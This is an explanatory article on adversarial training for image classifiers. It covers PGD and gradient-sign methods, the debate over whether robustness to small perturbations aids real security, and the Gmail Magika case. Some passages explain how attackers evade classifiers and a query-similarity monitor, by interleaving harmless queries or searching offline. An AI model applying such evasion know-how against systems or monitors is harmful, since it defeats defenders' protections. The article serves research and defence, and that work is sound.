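# Adversarial training as data augmentation and as a step towards wider machine-learning security

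## Adversarial training and the two uses claimed for it

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make that model fail. Researchers developed it in the 2010s, mostly on image recognition, after they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network mislabel a photograph. It is still one of the main defences against such changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, lists it as one of three families of defence that have withstood stronger attacks.

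Researchers have also claimed two wider uses for this work. The first is to provide extra training data, in the form of the altered inputs, even for a model that nobody will attack. The second is to serve as a first step towards securing machine learning against other kinds of attack, by starting with a defence against small changes. How plausible each claim looks depends a good deal on what the training procedure requires of a model and what it leaves out.

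### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label, such as "panda". A neural-network classifier uses the input and a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights $\theta$, to compute a score for each possible label, then returns the label with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly those scores fit the correct label $y$ for input $x$. The loss is near zero when the correct label scores far above all the others, and large when a wrong label scores far above the correct one.

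Training uses gradients to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights contains one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program computes this gradient on a small batch of examples, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input $x$, with the weights held fixed. It then gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Anyone who has a copy of the network can compute it.

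An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model make a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this broad definition, as does *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) by Goodfellow, who coined the term. The definition covers a stop sign with stickers or a spam email with its telltale words misspelt. Most research has dealt with a much narrower case, in which the attacker starts from an image that the model classifies correctly and adds a perturbation $\delta$ that is small by some norm.

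A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, here the changes made to an image's pixels. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) sets out the usual four: $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, $\ell_2$ the straight-line distance between the two images, $\ell_1$ the total of all the changes, and $\ell_0$ the number of pixels changed. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by the chosen norm. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8. Much smaller changes can be enough to fool a network. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon" by altering each pixel by about the smallest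 step that an ordinary image file can record.

Goodfellow justifies the budget as a way to label altered images, rather than as a theory of what people fail to see. Researchers need correct labels to score a classifier on these images, and asking people to label each one is slow and expensive. An image close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the true class, and the set-up is meant for measurement, not for describing how real attackers behave.

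### The training procedure

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

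The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, given the current weights. For the outer minimum, the trainer chooses the weights that minimize the average of this loss, where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over examples drawn from the data distribution $D$. If training could bring this average close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation would fool the network.

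Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). With the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Shift each image to a random starting point within the budget of 8.
3. Seven times over, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, move every pixel by 2 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and pull back any pixel that has strayed more than 8 from its original value.
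4. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and update the weights to reduce it.

The next batch gets fresh perturbations, made against the weights as they now are. In symbols, the third item is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, the pulling back into the allowed region. Each of the seven rounds needs its own gradient, so a single update of the weights costs roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

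The fourth item needs some justification, because the best attack changes as soon as the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient taken at the worst point gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately. Mądry and colleagues concede both points and rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

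The older and cheaper method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It spends the whole budget in one move:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

In training, they gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on these one-step examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error rate on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. If the loss surface curves within the perturbation budget, a single long step can land on a fairly harmless point and miss a much worse one nearby. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness against PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for one-step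 training to work. *Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, still lists this kind of collapse, usually called "catastrophic overfitting", among four major challenges.

Attacks that take many steps, such as PGD, do better, though without a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 45.8% robust accuracy (here, accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack within the budget). With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Network size also mattered, since very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class.

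### Chosen perturbations and random noise

Mechanically, adversarial training is a form of data augmentation, since it trains a model on altered copies of the data that keep their labels. Zhao and colleagues classify it this way, alongside cropping and blending images. It differs from those methods in how it chooses the alteration, and a linear classifier is enough to show how much that choice matters.

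Suppose a model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. The score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and the model outputs "yes" when the score is above zero. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.03. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.03 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.03 to every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.003, so together they lower it by 0.3. If changes of the same size have random signs instead, most of them cancel. The average change in the score is then zero, with a standard deviation of 0.003 × √100, or 0.03.

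So an input with a score of 0.2 drops to −0.1 under the chosen perturbation, and the answer flips. For random signs to flip it, at least 84 of the 100 would have to fall the wrong way, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. The gap also widens with size: the worst case grows with the number of inputs and the random case only with its square root, so at 10,000 inputs the ratio is 100 to 1. (In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, and a single gradient-sign step finds the worst case exactly.)

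Noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial examples. A typical noisy copy is hardly any harder for the model than the original. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations. The networks misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign examples after training on one type of noise and 90.4% after training on another, about the same as an undefended network. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among the noisy ones.

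Adversarial training also differs from familiar augmentation in how likely its examples are to occur in use. People flip and shift training images because they expect the model to encounter similar images, but adversarial perturbations almost never arise naturally. They are informative because they target the model's mistakes, though these may be mistakes that the model would never make unless attacked. Goodfellow writes that if the attacker commits to a method first and the defender trains on the results, the defender usually wins, and the exercise is not much more interesting than standard augmentation. It is harder to defend against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

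Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear example to argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly, using the fact that many networks are made of linear pieces joined together. Clean images and their gradient-sign versions lay on different pieces, and the networks bent more along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. This counts against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples, but the arithmetic of many small, aligned changes still holds, and so does the experiment with noise.

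### What there is to secure

An attacker may have goals other than causing a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by whether they violate integrity, privacy or availability. Apart from stopping availability attacks, which degrade a service or shut it down, a defender has four goals.

| Security goal | Attacks against it | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs under attack | Adversarial examples at the time of use (evasion) | Control of the input |
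| Untampered learning | Poisoning: tampering with training data to change what the model learns. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger | Control of some training data; for a backdoor, of the input too |
| Confidential training data | Membership inference: working out whether a given record was in the training data. Model inversion: reconstructing what the data looked like | Access to the model's answers, or to the model itself |
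| Protection of the model from copying | Model theft, also called extraction | Access to the model's answers |

The EU's AI Act similarly lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks among the weaknesses that measures for high-risk systems should address (Article 15(5), in the copy published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX).

The min-max objective addresses only part of the first row of the table. Its inner maximum ranges over small changes to inputs. The objective assumes that nobody has tampered with the training images and labels, and it contains no penalty for a model whose outputs reveal its training data or make it easy to copy. If adversarial training helps with the other three goals, it does so as a side effect or because someone has replaced $\delta$ with something else.

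### The augmentation role and the stepping-stone role

The augmentation claim is that adversarial examples are useful as extra training data even if nobody attacks the model. It goes back to the 2014 paper, where adversarial training also cut the error on clean digits slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Chen and Liu say more generally that well-designed adversarial examples can improve ordinary accuracy and robustness together. The claim also extends to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, such as images from a new camera or in bad weather. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats robustness to such shifts as natural robustness and distinguishes it from adversarial robustness, which is sensible because a model could easily have one without the other.

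Good evidence for the augmentation role would be a model that does better on clean or naturally shifted data than the same model trained with ordinary augmentation and the same amount of computation. Matching the computation is a demanding condition because each adversarial training update takes eight times as much. Evidence against the role would be a drop in clean accuracy, which Vassilev and colleagues report as usual for adversarial training, or gains that a less computationally intensive augmentation could match.

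The stepping-stone claim is that work on small-perturbation defences leads to security against other, more realistic attacks. In their abstract, Mądry and colleagues call robustness to well-defined classes of attacker "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models". The hope predates their paper. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, norm-bounded examples were meant in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would generalise to other problems. Goodfellow recalls hoping that something simple, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would do well both on the points that the norm makes measurable and on those that are hard to measure. By 2018 he was calling the outcome disappointing.

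The hope that adversarial training would lead to wider security made sense only if it taught networks to resist small perturbations by improving how they recognise objects such as pandas. Resistance to small perturbations should then predict good performance elsewhere. It predicts very little if a network resists these perturbations only because it was trained on the same kind.

The claim also has a stronger and a weaker version, and people do not always make clear which they mean. The stronger version is that a model trained against small perturbations is itself safer against other attacks. Experiments can settle this fairly directly by measuring whether adaptive attackers who use a different norm, a large and visible change, poisoned data or membership inference succeed less often than they do against an ordinary model. It would count against this version if the model were robust only within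 the perturbation budget used in training, or if the defence protected one goal in the table at the expense of another.

The weaker version of the claim is that the research produces methods and understanding that later defences need, even though the models themselves may be no safer. Goodfellow takes roughly this position in a footnote to the 2018 paper, where he calls work on small perturbations a useful form of basic research that may have implications for security later. This version is much harder to refute because it sets no date by which the benefits must appear. The fairest test is probably to look back at whether defences against realistic attacks grew out of this work, and whether they would have appeared without it.

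## The dispute over whether small-perturbation defences improve security

The attacker in the min-max objective receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which gave security as the reason for the work. They then looked for a real attacker who would have to follow these rules and found none. Their criticism covers only papers that claim a security benefit, so it does not affect the use of adversarial training as data augmentation. It does directly challenge the idea that adversarial training is a step towards wider security, and researchers are still arguing about it.

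### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit to a model.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
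| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to a person | Getting a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate who streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border because they don't want the stream to be blocked. An attacker may still prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. If that fails, the attacker can make a bigger change or start from a different image. Norms are also a bad measure of subtlety. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

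Many of the papers use the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Either method works in any light and from any angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning, whereas a pattern computed against one network may not work on the network in the car. Carmakers already have to cope with missing signs, since the wind blows them down. A classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well is not obviously an improvement.

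Malware is a better example, because the attackers are real and have money at stake. But malware authors write the whole file. The more sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomise the code that decrypts it, so they have no reason to start from a random sample and change a few features. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an imperfect malware classifier can be useful if it relies on features that are hard to change.

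*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum commentary on the paper, suggests that the small-perturbation problem attracted so many researchers because one short equation defines it and working on it requires no domain knowledge.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran two small trials on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the leading defence on that dataset. Nobody had broken it within the limit it was designed for, which let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first trial, Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. In the second, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. This attack used no knowledge of the network and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error.

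A person could still read the digits in both trials. Training with a larger perturbation budget would not have fixed the first problem, because a budget large enough to include those background changes would also include images of other digits, which would then be mislabelled. Results from one toy dataset cannot establish how far robustness carries over to other attacks, but they show that a network can have excellent robust accuracy and still fail when someone alters an image with a pen.

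### Attacks without any perturbation

In the test-set attack, the simplest in the paper, the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model with a clean error rate above zero is vulnerable, and a defence that raises clean error makes the attack easier. Mądry and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks, of which the ordinary one misclassifies about 1 in 21 clean images and the adversarially trained one about 1 in 8.

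Most of the paper's authors conclude from this that a model which errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees in a subsection under his name. He thinks the volume of errors is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which picks out a single point near each image. These points have no volume, but an undefended network misclassifies most of them, and an attacker who can compute the gradient can locate them exactly.

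This seems right as an objection to counting volume. It is less helpful to adversarial training than it first appears, because an ordinary mistake on an unaltered image is also easy to find and repeat. Goodfellow drew that conclusion himself a year later. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out what happens when the attacker finds one mistake and then sends the same input again and again. With a clean error rate of $r$, the first mistake takes $1/r$ tries on average. If the attacker can send $m$ inputs in total, the error rate under attack is about

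$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier with only 2% clean error would make its first mistake after about 50 images. If an attacker then kept resubmitting the misclassified image, the error rate over 10,000 inputs would be about 99.5%. Goodfellow writes that adversarial training does not help against this attack and often does slight harm by raising the clean error rate, $r$.

He also rejects his former co-authors' advice to focus on lowering the error rate on clean inputs. To keep the attacker's success down to 5% over 10,000 inputs, that rate would have to be about 0.01%, which may be unattainable on tasks where some inputs are ambiguous. Randomizing the model's answers doesn't help much either, because an attacker can look for an input on which the wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

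How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can experiment safely. In Goodfellow's first example, someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded door risks arrest on every attempt. The usual robust accuracy is useful here because a low chance of success deters people from trying, though it is much less useful if the attacker can buy the same system and test glasses at home. In his second example, someone trying to get a fake video past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and then spread whichever one gets through. Attacks are also harder when the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, especially in tasks such as speech recognition, which have an enormous number of possible outputs.

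Goodfellow proposes a dynamic model, one that keeps changing after its release. His deliberately crude example is a classifier that stores every input and declines to answer when it receives one twice. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an input that the model got wrong, and the error rate stays at or below $r$. But attackers can add a little noise to each copy or, if they have the model, collect thousands of different mistakes in advance. A spam filter built this way would also refuse to judge the second copy of any legitimate email sent to two people. Goodfellow offers the scheme only as proof that a changing model can beat every fixed one against at least one attack. He expects dynamic behaviour to be necessary but not sufficient, and suspects that several defences will have to work together before any of them shows a measurable benefit.

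### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of small-perturbation research can concede most of this criticism and still argue that the work is necessary. An attacker who can change anything can also make small changes, so a model that fails under small changes cannot be secure against that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a stronger attacker can always mimic a weaker one, and they use this fact to spot faulty evaluations.

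The logic is sound, but it applies only to attackers who can make the small change. Altering individual pixels precisely requires control of the exact digital input, which someone uploading a file has but someone standing in front of a camera does not. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report on a full-access review of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They concluded that most of the attackers who mattered could not make small changes to a model's input, and would not have been limited to small changes if they could. An attacker must also find the right change, which usually requires a copy of the model, a good substitute for it or many queries.

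Another problem with "necessary" is that it refers to perfect security, which nobody has. Security engineers mostly try to make attacks cost more than they are worth. By this standard, which Evtimov and colleagues call work factor, blocking one method raises the attacker's cost only to that of the next cheapest method. Suppose it costs $10 to cover a sign and $1,000 to compute a perturbation for it. If a defence raises the cost of the perturbation to $10,000, the attacker can still cover the sign for $10.

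Resistance to small changes is necessary in practice against an attacker who controls the exact input, can study the model and has no easier way to attack the system. Such attackers exist, but they are a much smaller group than researchers implied.

Even there, small changes may not be the right place to start. A model that resisted every content-preserving change would resist the small ones too, but training on small ones may bring a model no closer to resisting them all. Gilmer and colleagues apply the "necessary step" argument instead to simple random transformations, such as rotations, lines and background noise. They recommend training on some types of transformation and testing on others. Crude attackers already exist, so progress on these transformations would be useful even before the larger goal is reached. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018),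 a blog post on the paper, quotes a result in which picking the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy by 72% on CIFAR-10. Its author would worry first about large numbers of internet trolls trying crude attacks.

### How common attacks would have to be

Goodfellow's dissent also contains a more practical suggestion. It is too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever turn up and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one, so developers should estimate how often attacks happen and choose the model accordingly. The calculation is short. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, $\Delta_c$ the extra clean error that a defence causes, and $\Delta_a$ the error it saves on attacked inputs. The defence adds $(1-p)\Delta_c$ to the overall error and removes $p\,\Delta_a$, so it pays off when

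$$p > \frac{\Delta_c}{\Delta_c + \Delta_a}$$

Suppose a defence raises error on clean inputs from 5% to 15% and lowers error under attack from 100% to 50%. The defended model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers supply more than 10 / (10 + 50), or about 17%, of the inputs.

Real figures can be very close to this. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained the same CIFAR-10 network with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 82.6% and raised accuracy under PGD from 2.3% to 51.6%, which gives a break-even share of 17.5%. The share rises to 21% for an attack that uses only the model's answers, because the ordinary network is more accurate under that attack than under PGD.

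The example in the 2018 paper looks more favourable. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). That paper's defence adds a penalty to adversarial training when a clean image and its altered copy get different scores. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the defence was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training was never the best choice, however often attackers were present. In Kannan and colleagues' tests, its accuracy under the strongest attacks was 3.9%, compared with 27.9% for the new defence and 0.7% for no defence.

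The 7.1% figure did not hold up under a stronger attack. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that this attack, within the same budget, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.1%. If the original plot used the accuracies above, the defence lowered clean accuracy by about two points. A gain of at most 0.1 points under attack would then put the break-even share above 95%. Kannan and colleagues had warned that their defence was not enough to secure a real system and that someone might break it. The stronger attack's success is a reason to distrust any break-even figure based on a single round of testing.

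The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the first example falls from 17% to 2%, so a bank or a malware scanner could reasonably accept a defence that a photo-sorting service would reject. However, the formula assumes that attackers will keep using the method the defence was built for. If they switch to another, $\Delta_a$ shrinks and the break-even share rises.

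### What attackers do in practice

There is little evidence on the actual share, but it suggests that the share is very low. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked about 4,600 of these by eye, stopping once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

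The attackers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20. Some left the logo out. None of these tricks requires gradients, and phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

If the rest of the uncertain pages were similar, there were about 200 evasive pages in the month, or roughly a tenth of a percent of all inputs at most. That is far below 7% or 17%, and it includes every kind of evasion, not just small perturbations. The figure is probably too low, because a page that completely evaded the detector would never have been marked as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how any page was made. A search of a database of over 1,600 AI failures returned only eight results for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning"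 together, but victims of a successful attack may not know about it.

In one contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams evaded every detector with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Many papers measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which would make the 320-query team the most efficient. Yet its two members, both professional security researchers, relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and finished on the last of the 42 days, while the person who needed 608 queries worked alone and finished in 12 days. The query counts left out most of the attackers' effort.

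Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth included experiments on real systems.

This view was still current in 2026, at least among people who work on network intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients, and describes most defences against such attacks as resource-intensive and of little benefit. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and presents no new field data, so it is better evidence that the opinion has persisted than that anyone has rechecked it. Its technical reasons are specific to the field: outsiders cannot see the gradients or easily query the detector,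 and the features of network traffic depend on one another, which rules out many perturbations.

### Defending the system instead of the model

Deployed models also have other defences around them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the layers that Facebook uses against spam. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual activity. A classifier judges the content only after these checks, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often lay in the code that combined several models' outputs, where making each model more accurate would not have helped. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with complete knowledge of the system. Limiting failed attempts could therefore stop many attacks that the model alone would not.

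Eykholt and colleagues make this into a criticism of how the field judges its own work. In their view, reviewers accept attacks that assume almost unlimited access, then reject defences that are less than perfect against such attacks. At two major security conferences in 2023 they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and 4 on defences. One of the attacks was meant to let a hospital employee hide improper access to patient records. In its partial-knowledge version, the employee would need to know about 24,700 record requests in a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140. (Both Eykholt and Evtimov had worked on the 2017 study that fooled classifiers with stickers on stop signs, so some of this criticism comes from people who built the attacks.)

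Their main experiment used a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it is nearly identical to any of them. Searching for an adversarial example normally produces a run of nearly identical queries. The monitor raised no false alarms on more than 130,000 ordinary images and voice commands. PGD evaded it in 41 of 100 trials against an ordinary network, but in only 7 of 100 against an adversarially trained one.

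The difference between 41 and 7 is good evidence in favour of adversarial training, though Eykholt and colleagues give it little emphasis. With no monitor, PGD succeeded every time against both networks, after an average of 21 queries against the adversarially trained network and 7 against the other. The 14 extra queries are not much protection by themselves, but they gave the monitor more chances to detect the attack. This fits Goodfellow's guess about combined defences.

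The monitor also has limits. Attackers who sent 35 rounds of harmless images between their real queries evaded it in 25 of 100 trials, and with longer gaps they nearly always succeeded. More importantly, an attacker with a private copy of the model can do all the searching offline, where no monitor will record it.

### The Gmail case

Gmail was vulnerable to this kind of attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied Magika, a neural network that identifies an attachment's file type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers could make Magika misidentify 90% of files while the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they then got a malicious attachment delivered to their own account.

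This attacker meets all the conditions that make resistance to small changes necessary. The sender controls every byte of the file and can study the model at leisure. Fooling the network that chooses the scanner is also easier than hiding malicious behaviour from the scanner itself. Nasr and colleagues say a real attacker ought to use gradients in this case, but agree that very few attackers are known to have done so.

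This attack is still not the example that Gilmer and colleagues failed to find, because the attacker had no need to keep the perturbation small. No person inspects the bytes of an attachment, and changing 1,000 bytes would work just as well if the file still ran. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and count bytes only as a rough measure of how hard the attack is. Small perturbations were a danger here because they were enough for the attack to work.

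Adversarial training did poorly. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes took it below 90%. In each case, attacks that changed more bytes than the model was trained against succeeded almost every time. Even if the 10-byte version had raised accuracy under attack from zero to 97%, it would have reduced total errors only if attackers altered more than about 2% of all files. One could defend the lower clean accuracy by arguing that missing a virus is much worse than misrouting a harmless file, but a small loss of accuracy affects millions of Gmail users.

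Nasr and colleagues developed a different defence, which depends on keeping some details of the deployed model secret. An attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. The researchers aimed to make the file-type model hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They did not try to eliminate adversarial examples, which they note researchers have failed to do in over a decade. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail.

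## Adversarial examples as extra training data for accuracy and natural variation

Even when nobody attacks a model, training it on adversarial examples sometimes improves its accuracy on ordinary clean inputs or on natural variations such as foggy photographs, drawings of familiar objects or recordings from a new microphone. The results depend heavily on the size of the perturbations and on whether clean images stay in the training data. Settings that make a good defence against attacks tend to be bad for this kind of data augmentation.

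### Early gains and virtual adversarial training

In 2014 Goodfellow reported that adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on clean MNIST digits. By 2018 he wrote that adversarial examples had only temporarily improved supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, but he thought a more lasting improvement was possible. He was more positive about semi-supervised learning, in which only a few examples have labels. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues had introduced in 2015, was the best method in a large 2018 benchmark of semi-supervised learning.

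Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct label to compute its attack. Virtual adversarial training uses the model's own prediction instead. For each image $x$, the training program searches for the small perturbation $r$ that changes the predicted probabilities most, and adds the size of that change to the loss:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+r)\right)$$

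Here $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the possible labels, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The formula contains no label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images. The penalty is larger when the boundary between two classes runs through a group of similar images, so training tends to extend the label on one image to its neighbours.

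This success supports the augmentation claim, but only where labels are scarce. According to *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), adversarial examples had helped in earlier work with fully labelled data only on small datasets such as MNIST. On larger datasets, they had helped only in semi-supervised learning with many extra unlabelled images.

### Why clean accuracy usually falls

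On larger labelled datasets, adversarial training usually reduced clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues put the typical drop at about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. There are several explanations, and more than one may be true.

One possible explanation for the drop in clean accuracy is that the network has to give up useful information. Suppose a network identifies dogs more accurately from a faint texture and the animal's outline together than from the outline alone. If an attacker is allowed to change the image enough to reverse the texture, adversarial training pushes the network to ignore it, and clean accuracy falls. Xie and colleagues cite an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Others disagree, arguing that a classifier could be both accurate and robust if its outputs changed slowly enough as the input changed.

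Other explanations are that fitting a whole neighbourhood around each image may take more training data, or a larger network, than fitting the image alone. Xie and colleagues found some support for the explanation about network size. They first tried their method on eight networks with perturbation budgets from 1 to 4 (out of 255). The smallest network did best with a budget of 1 and the largest with a budget of 4, and the largest improved slightly more when they raised the budget to 6.

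Their explanation is that adversarial images and clean images come from different distributions, so a network trained on one kind fits the other slightly less well. To test this, they trained EfficientNet networks, which range from the small B0 to the large B7, on ImageNet. Training B3 only on adversarial images lowered its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. When they switched to clean images for the last part of training, B3 recovered to within 0.2 points of ordinary training, and B7 ended 0.3 points above it. Training on adversarial images evidently helped B7, as long as it finished on the kind of image it would be tested on.

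Researchers were still trying to reconcile clean accuracy with robustness in 2026, for example in *Robust Alignment*.

### AdvProp

Xie and colleagues built their method, AdvProp, around batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each internal feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. During training, the network also keeps running averages of these statistics, which it later uses to classify single images.

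Mixing clean and adversarial images in a batch distorts this step. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 1, which is wrong for both. The stored average is also 1, so the network will rescale clean images wrongly after training. AdvProp avoids this by giving the network a second, auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers. One training step runs as follows.

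1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Use PGD to make an adversarial copy of each, running the network with its auxiliary layers.
3. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers, and the loss on the adversarial copies with the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

All the other layers are shared, so whatever they learn from the adversarial copies is also available for clean images. The auxiliary layers add about 0.5% to the number of parameters in B7 during training. After training, the developers discard them and use only the main ones.

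Xie and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet and on three harder collections. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to photographs at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with that of a painting but keeps the shapes. For B7, they also reported results for a version trained on clean and adversarial images together, without separate layers.

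| Test set | Ordinary training | Clean and adversarial images, shared layers | AdvProp |
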